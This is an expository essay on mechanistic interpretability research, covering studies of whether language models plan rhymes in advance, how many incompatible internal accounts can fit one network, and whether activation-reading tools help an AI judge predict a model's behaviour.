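The dispute began with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce what Haiku's MLP blocks compute. The transcoder has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can recognise what many of them respond to. The researchers started from the word "rabbit" and traced backwards to the features that contributed to it. The resulting diagram describes the transcoder rather than Haiku, so they treated it as a set of hypotheses and tested them by changing features in Haiku.

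The researchers had expected the model to improvise the rhyme. Instead, they traced it back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" and let the model write the line again, the wording before the rhyme changed to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

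Improvisation does not easily explain the changes in wording, because an intervention that only forced the last word would have left the rest of the line unchanged. However, the 70 percent figure shows only that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers have inserted, even one like "green" that breaks the rhyme. Suppressing a word that the model came up with itself is a better test of what it normally does, but Lindsey and colleagues describe that test in detail for only one couplet.

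"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned. There is good reason to think Haiku plans some of its rhymes, but we can't tell from this study how often.

Another Anthropic team, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), repeated the carrot test on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. At the line break, the description mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". The team changed these to "mouse" and "house" (and the carrots to cheese), converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference between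 the two to Opus 4.6's activations at the line break only. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time.

This result is useful support because it comes from a very different tool. But the test used the same couplet, and before the intervention Opus 4.6 produced the same second line as Haiku. That line had been online since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have memorised it. If it did, the test shows little about how the model composes a new line.

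### Whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it

Most other research has used open models, which are often much smaller and whose weights anyone can download. A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, so a "2B" model has about 2 billion.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Google's Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it early removed that word, changed the next word, and changed something in between. No feature met these criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last moment, as expected if the model was improvising. By the same criteria, this model did plan in some programming tasks, so even a finding about one model may hold only for one kind of task.

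Maar, Paperno and colleagues (January 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about small models in *What's the Plan?*. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In each model, they took the average activations for many first lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and subtracted them from the average for another, such as "-ight". Adding the difference at the last word of a new first line steered every model towards the second rhyme.

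That result alone fits both theories, since an improviser also has to get the sound from that word. Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the rest of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. For instance, they might see whether it followed "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick". All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering also tended to lead to the new rhyme. When steered from "-ing" to "-ight", Gemma 2 9B changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

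They concluded that planning is universal in models of this kind, even those with 1B parameters. I would not go that far, because the topic of the poem could explain some of the evidence. First lines that end in "night" or "bright" are often about light and darkness, and so are the lines that follow, so "light" is a likely last word whether or not the model planned a rhyme. Steering does not remove this problem, because a steering vector averaged over such lines may carry their topic as well as their sound.

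Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They say a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to produce that word or concept (forward planning) and to write earlier text that leads up to it (backward planning). They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

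A simple case is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14B model consistently got "an" right. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, so the model was planning, but only one word ahead.

In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen3 models showed little sign of a plan when they started the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound from it. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8B and 14B models use the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with the 14B model's ordinary rhyming rate of about 60 percent.

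Hanna and Ameisen then took the lines written under steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model did no better with these lines than with the original ones. The steering had changed the wording but had not clearly made the new rhyme easier.

This conflicts with the gap-filling results, though perhaps less than it seems. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer. This pushes the model strongly towards the rhyme whatever the preceding words are, so it could hide a small benefit from those words. They also found some features in the larger models that prepare for a word over a short phrase, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". Under Maar and colleagues' test, that would count as leading up to the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that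 carry the rhyme into the second line, and these usually affect the output only towards the end of the line.

Many of these models may therefore begin the line without regard to the rhyme and prepare for it only in the last few words. Neither theory quite describes this. It would be more informative to ask how many words before the end of the line the rhyme starts to influence what the model writes.

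### Where the model keeps the rhyme

A model could plan a rhyme without using the line break, since it can also attend to the last word of the first line from later tokens. But an effect at the line break was a large part of the evidence from Haiku, and other groups have looked for the same effect.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of their models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In both, it changed the words leading up to the rhyme about as much as steering at the last word did. When they stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to just one of these two positions, it could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme using the other, but it mostly failed when they blocked both.

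In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line, so information about the rhyme was concentrated at the line break.

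They then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on the "fear" version, saved its activations at one token, and used them to replace the activations at the same token in the "fright" version. If the second line now rhymed with "fear", the model must have been using the information at that token. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations in every layer.

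| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break to choose its rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word before the line break, but from around layer 30 of 62 it depended on the line break itself. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. The other large models also had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there.

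The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 attempts at each. Still, the difference between 67 percent and 1 or 2 percent is far too large to be sampling error, and the paired words make it unlikely that the poem's topic explains the result. But the experiment measured only the final rhyme, so it shows where the information is but not how early the model begins to write towards that rhyme. The steering results from Maar and colleagues show when this begins in Gemma 3 27B.

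### Jacopin's three claims

In September 2026, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, divided the original finding about Haiku into three claims:

1. An intervention works at only one position in the text.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Jacopin tested these on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before the final rhyme. The intervention suppressed features for the expected rhyme and added a feature for a different word, such as "around", at each token in turn.

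The first claim held in all seven combinations. But the effective position was at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the missing word, and the line breaks had no effect. Of a wider set of 444 tests, 247 showed a detectable effect, and in all 247 it was greatest at the final token.

An improviser would have a single effective position because it chooses the word at the last moment, so pushing it towards "around" would work only then. A planner could also have a single effective position, at the line break. The first claim therefore doesn't favour either theory until we know which position it is. Randomly chosen features had much smaller effects, but these were also largest at the end of the prompt, so the peak partly reflects how easy it is to influence the next word from there.

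A few months earlier, Jacopin had found the same kind of peak and described it, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), as consistent with Anthropic's results for Haiku. The September paper points out that the peak supported only the first claim. It also corrects a mistake in the earlier analysis, which had read activations from the wrong place in the network and so reported rhyme features as active when they were not.

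A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan. So Jacopin ended the prompts at the line break before the last line and intervened there, leaving the model to write the whole line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" is the injected word and "out" keeps the poem's original rhyme.

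All these tests could have failed because they used the wrong features. Jacopin looked for features that push the model towards outputting a rhyming word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a finished line. Jacopin's method tends to find features that act just before the model outputs the word, so it might miss a plan formed earlier.

The last experiment avoided this problem by using no features. Jacopin took two poems that were identical up to the final word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. When the model then wrote the fourth line, it switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. This difference could easily be due to chance.

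Without the replacement, Gemma 2 2B produced the expected rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 lines. Even so, if the line break had determined the rhyme, the replacement should have redirected about 350 lines, but it redirected 11. Jacopin calculated that the experiment could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4 percent. The replacement also slightly changed how lines began, so it did reach the rest of the network.

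### What a failure to find a plan shows

Jacopin concludes that the second and third claims were "not recovered" in these models, but avoids saying the results refute them. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding, and reviewers objected that the evidence did not support this.

The distinction is sensible, partly because the original finding was about Haiku. Even a clear failure in Gemma 2 2B doesn't show what happens in Haiku, and researchers outside Anthropic cannot run the experiment on Haiku because its weights are not public. Psychologists who test twenty volunteers can usually assume that other people do the task in roughly the same way, but there is no good reason to assume this about language models from different companies, and the table above suggests that it is false.

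The other reason is that a model with no plan at the line break may not be improvising. Jacopin's replacement left the last word of the third line untouched, so the model could still attend to it. If Gemma 2 2B stores the rhyme at that word, as Maar and colleagues' steering suggests, the line-break test would give the same result whether the model used the rhyme early or late in the next line.

Even so, the replacement experiment is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not store its rhyme at the line break in these poems. The searches for individual features are much weaker evidence, because they could miss a plan represented in an unfamiliar form.

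### Why the studies disagree

One explanation is that Jacopin's models are far smaller than Haiku. Some evidence supports this. Within the Gemma 3 family, the line break had no effect at 12B and a large one at 27B, and larger Qwen3 models were better at choosing between "a" and "an". But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B did not use the line break and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did. Something about how Google designed or trained these Gemma models probably matters too, and nobody has identified it.

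Another possibility is that the tools miss existing plans. This could well be true of the transcoders, which failed to reveal a planned word in half of Haiku's poems. But it is a poor explanation for the results at the line break, because replacing all the activations there also replaces whatever the transcoders missed. This method can detect an effect, as it did in Gemma 3 27B, but it could still miss a plan kept at another token.

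The remaining explanation is that small models do not plan their rhymes. This fits the results from Jacopin and from Nainani and colleagues. It fits the results of the gap-filling test only if the poems' topics or the last few words of each line explain them.

A better experiment would combine two of these designs. Researchers could have each model write many second lines for pairs of first lines like the ones ending in "fright" and "fear". They could then keep only the first two words of each second line, then the first four and so on, and have the model finish it without seeing the first line. If lines that followed "fear" still ended in words like "appear" unusually often, even when cut after a few words, the model must have started writing towards the rhyme by then. This part needs only the model's behaviour. Next, they could replace activations at the first line's last word or at the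 line break and see which replacement changes those early words.

The three explanations predict different results. If small models improvise, their early words should be the same whichever rhyme the line requires. If the tools have missed a plan, the early words should differ with the rhyme even in models where the line break has no effect, and replacing activations at the last word might show where the plan is. If size is what matters, the early words should depend more on the rhyme in the larger models of each family.

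Until someone does this, the answer depends on the model. The evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme in at least some poems, and that this includes choosing between particular words. Among open models, Gemma 3 27B has the strongest evidence. Two groups using different poems found that it relies on the line break, and one of them found that steering there also changes the words before the rhyme. The evidence for Gemma 2 9B is similar but comes from one group. These results show that the two Gemma models prepare for a sound, but they don't show that the models have already chosen a word.

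The evidence favours the view that the Qwen3 models up to 14B go back to the first line for the rhyme only late in the second, preparing at most a few words ahead. Gemma 2 2B probably improvises most of its rhymes, but the experiments have ruled out only a plan at the line break. Llama 3.1 70B gets its rhyme from the last word of the first line, but Ma and Rui did not test how early it starts to use that word, so whether it plans ahead is still an open question.

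## When several internal accounts fit the same network

In the disputes over addition and rhyme, researchers tested the accounts they had thought of, but could not check how many others would have passed the same tests. In a very small network, someone can check nearly all the possible accounts, and a large number of them pass.

An account of a network is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the allowed evidence. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it would fit an unlimited amount of data.

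### Two ways to compute "exactly one"

Suppose a machine receives two statements, a and b, and has to determine whether exactly one of them is true. It could compute "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Both formulas always give the right answer, but their intermediate results differ.

This invented network does the task, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The left unit adds a and b. The right unit calculates a + b − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the left unit's value minus twice the right unit's, and an output above one half means "yes".

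| a | b | Left unit | Right unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This table is a complete recording, but we still have to decide what the numbers mean. The right unit clearly computes "a and b". The left unit has three values. If we count both 1 and 2 as "true", it computes "a or b", and the network follows the either-but-not-both formula. If we count only 2 as "true", it computes "a and b", like the right unit. The left unit might also be counting the true statements.

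### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on this task and then searched it for explanations. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

In one strategy, researchers first look for a circuit that still gives the right answers when they remove the rest of the network, and then work out what each unit in the circuit computes. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation if it was consistent, meaning that applying a unit's proposed logical operation to the labels on its inputs always gave the unit's own label.

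The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that could hold its intermediate results. To test these units, researchers run the network on one input but swap in the activations the units had on another input. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's. The proportion of swaps for which the answers agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and Méloux and colleagues required 100 percent.

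Starting with the network, they found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Starting with algorithms, they tried only two formulas. Both matched the network, in 159 different ways in total, and a given algorithm fitted in several places in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with the network, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. These figures are too low, because the search skipped many of the larger circuits. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, though only up to four tasks. They had expected a fall, because a network trained on more tasks should have less spare capacity.

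These totals exaggerate the problem for cognitive theories. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different units, but a cognitive theory doesn't specify units. The largest totals also come from the weaker test, which only requires a circuit to give the right answers. However, two different formulas passed the swap test in the same network, which is awkward for cognitive theories.

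*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an example to explain why the circuit test is weak. Two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Three circuits pass the test: one unit alone, the other alone, or both together. If we preferred simpler explanations, we would discard the circuit with both units, which is the correct description, and have no basis for choosing between the other two. Forcing one unit on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out the circuit that uses only the other unit. Doing the same to the other unit leaves only the correct circuit.

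Extra tests of this kind can rule out accounts that had fitted perfectly, but can never make a failed account viable again. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the accounts.

### Different circuits that do the same job

It is sometimes harmless that several accounts fit the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. After seeing "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", a model should predict "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a fifth, mixed condition. They ran a circuit-finding program three times for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

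The program removes connections one by one if the output hardly changes without them. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rarer words were also larger. Someone who compared only the circuits' structure might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different methods.

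Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this when they tested what the circuits do. Connections the program selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to produce at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Activations taken from a run on rare words also worked as well in a run on common words as activations taken from another run on common words.

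This is probably because the models have several routes that can do the same job, as brains may have duplicate regions, and small details of the input determine which routes the program keeps.

The tests might also not have been sensitive enough to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or give an answer it had memorised in training. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Circuits for the same rule were interchangeable, but the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect when a model uses two methods, though in the Pythia models they could have missed an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points. They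 also could not detect specialisation inside a single component.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The swap test belongs to the theory of *causal abstraction*, which defines when an algorithm correctly describes a network. There has to be a translation from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

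Swapping a unit's value between runs can refute an account that fits every recording, as the invented network shows. Suppose someone claims that the left unit holds the number of true statements and the rest of the network only checks whether this number is one. We run the network with both statements true, but give the left unit the value 1 from a run with one true statement. If the claim were right, the output would mean "yes". But the right unit still holds 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which means "no". The either-but-not-both formula passes this test and the same test for every other swap of a single unit.

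*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. Researchers therefore usually assign each variable its own part of the network. Networks often spread information over many units, so researchers first recode a layer's activations reversibly and then assign the variables to separate parts of the recoded version. Most use a linear recoding, which works like rotating the axes of a graph.

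Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the recoding can be as complicated as we like. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that does the task, with perfect agreement on swaps, under five conditions:

1. Someone could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with pieces of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
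3. In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The swaps must also use values that real inputs could produce. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for most networks that people study, although the second and third can fail.

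Roughly, the result holds because the recoding can carry out the algorithm itself. Each layer still contains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough recoding can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate results and store each one separately. After a swap, it can convert the altered results into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. We then learn about the recoding from the match, but almost nothing about how the network does the task.

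*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this theorem to an older philosophical argument that, if "carrying out a computation" is defined loosely, every complex physical system carries out every computation. Philosophers had presumed that stricter causal requirements would rule this out. Causal abstraction is such a requirement, but it does not rule this out without a limit on the translation.

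Sutter and colleagues also trained complicated recodings on Pythia models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They compared the models with an algorithm that checks the order of the names and then picks the person who isn't giving. With a complicated recoding, the algorithm perfectly matched networks with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. With a linear recoding, it came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

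The theorem guarantees that a perfect recoding exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested a recoding on names that had not appeared in its training, it mostly failed. This suggests that testing on new names is a practical safeguard, because a recoding that captures something about how the network handles names in general should also work for those.

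### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A well-known neuroscience experiment showed that an analysis can produce positive results even when there is no effect to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

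Random networks can serve as a control in research on neural networks, as the salmon did in brain imaging. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. To score a feature, researchers have a language model describe what the feature responds to, then check how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, features from Pythia models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones.

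A random network still passes on much of the structure of its input, so a feature that responds to a single word is easy to find and describe. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not show. Features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words in the trained models, as more abstract features should, but not in the random ones.

The obvious control is to run the same analysis on many random networks. If B random networks are tested and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the chance of such a result when training has made no difference is at most about

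p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5 percent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes that use the activations of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat guessing in every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Li and colleagues had used the same kind of control on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

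Researchers can also randomise only part of a network to see what that part has learned. All these controls test an account only against the possibility that the network has learned nothing relevant, so they don't help us choose between two accounts of what it has learned.

### The sceptical argument

These results suggest a general argument against using a network's internals to choose between theories:

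1. Internal evidence supports an account of how a network does a task only if the account passes certain tests, such as the swap test.
2. Many incompatible accounts pass the same tests.
3. If two accounts pass the same tests equally well, the tests give no reason to prefer either.
4. So internal evidence gives no reason to prefer one account to its rival.

The conclusion does not follow, because premise 2 is only that many accounts pass, and the two rivals in dispute may not both be among them. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that both pass if the recoding has no limit, since every algorithm then passes. A sceptic who relies on the theorem therefore has a valid argument, but only against researchers who allow any recoding.

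One reply is to limit which recodings are allowed, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found that the success of linear recodings followed the model's own performance more closely as training went on, which is some evidence that linear recodings detect what the model has learned. But the researchers admitted that they could not justify this intuition formally, and some networks do seem to store information in non-linear forms. Linear recodings can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm.

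The limit is a linking assumption, like Henson's systematic mapping, so doubts about that assumption weaken the evidence but don't make it worthless. Researchers can also test the assumption by checking whether the recoding works on new inputs and fails on random networks.

Another reply is to claim only what all the surviving accounts have in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole set of accounts that fit. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change, and cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features but the same larger subspaces. This is good advice when the accounts differ only in which connections they include, as in the Pythia circuits, but it is less helpful when they differ on the point in dispute. For example, Clock and Pizza have in common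 only that the network puts numbers on circles, and nobody in that debate denied this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene. On this view, two accounts can both be good if they serve different purposes.

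This removes the problem for accounts at different levels of detail, but not for rivals at the same level. If two rivals predict different results for some intervention, the one that predicts correctly is preferable because it is more useful for prediction and control. If they agree about every possible intervention, there may be nothing left to dispute. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same results.

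### Ruling out one of two rivals

In the invented network, the one-without-the-other formula needs an intermediate result, "a and not b", that is true when only a is true and false when only b is true. But the network's only two hidden units each have the same value in both cases, so no recoding of those values can distinguish the cases. The recording therefore rules out this formula.

This evidence fits the either-but-not-both formula. It also fits the account that the network counts the true statements, provided that the two units hold the count together. The evidence therefore can't identify the network's algorithm, but it is a decisive reason to prefer the either-but-not-both formula to the other original formula.

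Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because the hidden layer loses information about the input, which their second condition rules out. This exception rarely applies to transformers. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding, and they think trained networks come close to this. To rule out an account of a language model, researchers therefore usually have to limit the recoding. They should apply the same limit to both accounts, so that neither fits better merely because its recoding was more flexible.

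The Pythia study is a realistic example. Its 75 circuits leave the exact set of connections undecided, but the researchers also compared two specific hypotheses, that the models copy rare and common words by the same method or by different ones. The transfer and swap tests favour the same method, and the experiment with two rules shows that these tests could have favoured different methods.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two sides might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The silenced side evidently recovered with help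 from the other, which counts against the view that each side works alone. Many detailed accounts of how the two sides communicate would still fit these results.

The two formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried, however, both passed every swap. Choosing between them would require another intervention for which they predict different results, even if no other account had fitted the network.

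## Whether internal findings add anything to behaviour

Some accounts of a network's internals may predict nothing new. Suppose a researcher notices that a model writes rhymes, looks inside it, and reports that it has features for rhyming. The report might be a *redescription*, which repeats the known behaviour in other words. A critic who calls a finding a redescription could mean any of three things, and only one of them would prevent us from using the finding to decide between theories.

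### Labels, levels and predictions

A critic might object that the researcher has only named parts of the network after the task. If a researcher finds a unit that is active just before a rhyme and calls it the rhyming unit, saying that the model rhymes because of its rhyming unit explains nothing. But the researcher could call the unit X17 and predict that switching it off will spoil the model's rhymes and leave its grammar intact, and that prediction could turn out to be false. Naming a unit after the task is harmless if the account still makes predictions when a code replaces the name.

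Or the critic might mean that the account restates the input-output rule at another level. The claim that all the addition networks turn the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum is one such restatement, and it can't favour Clock over Pizza. Still, learning which rule a network follows is informative if its behaviour so far fits more than one.

The objection that matters for deciding between theories is that an account of internal activity predicts nothing beyond the behaviour we already know. If so, every rival that fits this behaviour would do equally well, and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be 1 whatever anyone observed. Labels and restatements are a problem only when the account contains nothing else. Barez and colleagues note that researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, have recently called for falsifiable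 and reproducible claims.

An account of internal activity can answer the charge that it adds nothing to behavioural evidence by predicting what will happen when researchers change the activations, as the theory that Othello-GPT represents the board did. It can also predict how the model will respond to new inputs, but an informed observer might predict that just as well without looking inside. Experiments are needed to show whether internal findings improve on that observer's predictions.

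### Predicting the effect of an edit

In the most direct test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, August 2026) asked whether an AI judge could predict a model's behaviour better if it could read the model's activations as well as the text.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain an animation script. A function in the script took two numbers, named "max" and "min", multiplied a random fraction by the first, rounded down, and added the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the two numbers were renamed "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently caused the error.

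Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for such cases. They sampled 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour, suggested causes, and tested them by editing the prompt and sampling again. Each edit became a claim that it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because they too came from edits made to test a suggested cause.

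They then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, of which 682 were true.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools, up to five times per claim:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
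- A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on rhymes, describes activations in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, each with a short description.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the judge by AUROC, the probability that it rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

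The judge's AUROC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The researchers also varied the number of tool calls and how much text each call could cover. Across these settings, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or with judges from other companies. The AUROC of one of those judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural language autoencoder.

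Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop that autoencoder, so it is unlikely that they were looking for this result.

### What the tools left out

The tools did affect the judge's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, it changed its yes-or-no answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

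The descriptions of Gemma's activations sometimes helped the judge. In an earlier run, a user had asked for a small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its answer if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The judge correctly doubted this because the descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text.

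In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the judge became less confident that changing the default would change the answer. In fact, changing the default did change the answer.

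To find out why the tools didn't help overall, Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims where the edit had changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only three claims (0.6 percent). Searching every token in the conversation, rather than just those the judge had chosen, raised this to 1.2 percent.

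Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, so they carried some information. By themselves they gave an AUROC of 0.60. The judge had scored 0.77 on the same claims from the conversation alone, and adding the clues improved this by only 0.001. This is an example of the third kind of redescription, because the descriptions were informative but a reader could already get the same information from the conversation.

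The missing causal links also make sense, because a causal claim requires comparing what happens with and without the edit, and the judge could read activations only from the original conversation. Brain imaging researchers who use forward inference at least record both conditions.

### How far the result extends

Karvonen and colleagues let the judge read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment the judge was supposed to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against interventions, which have produced most of the good evidence about Othello, addition and rhyme. All three tools also worked from activations, and a tool that traces connections through the network's weights might do better.

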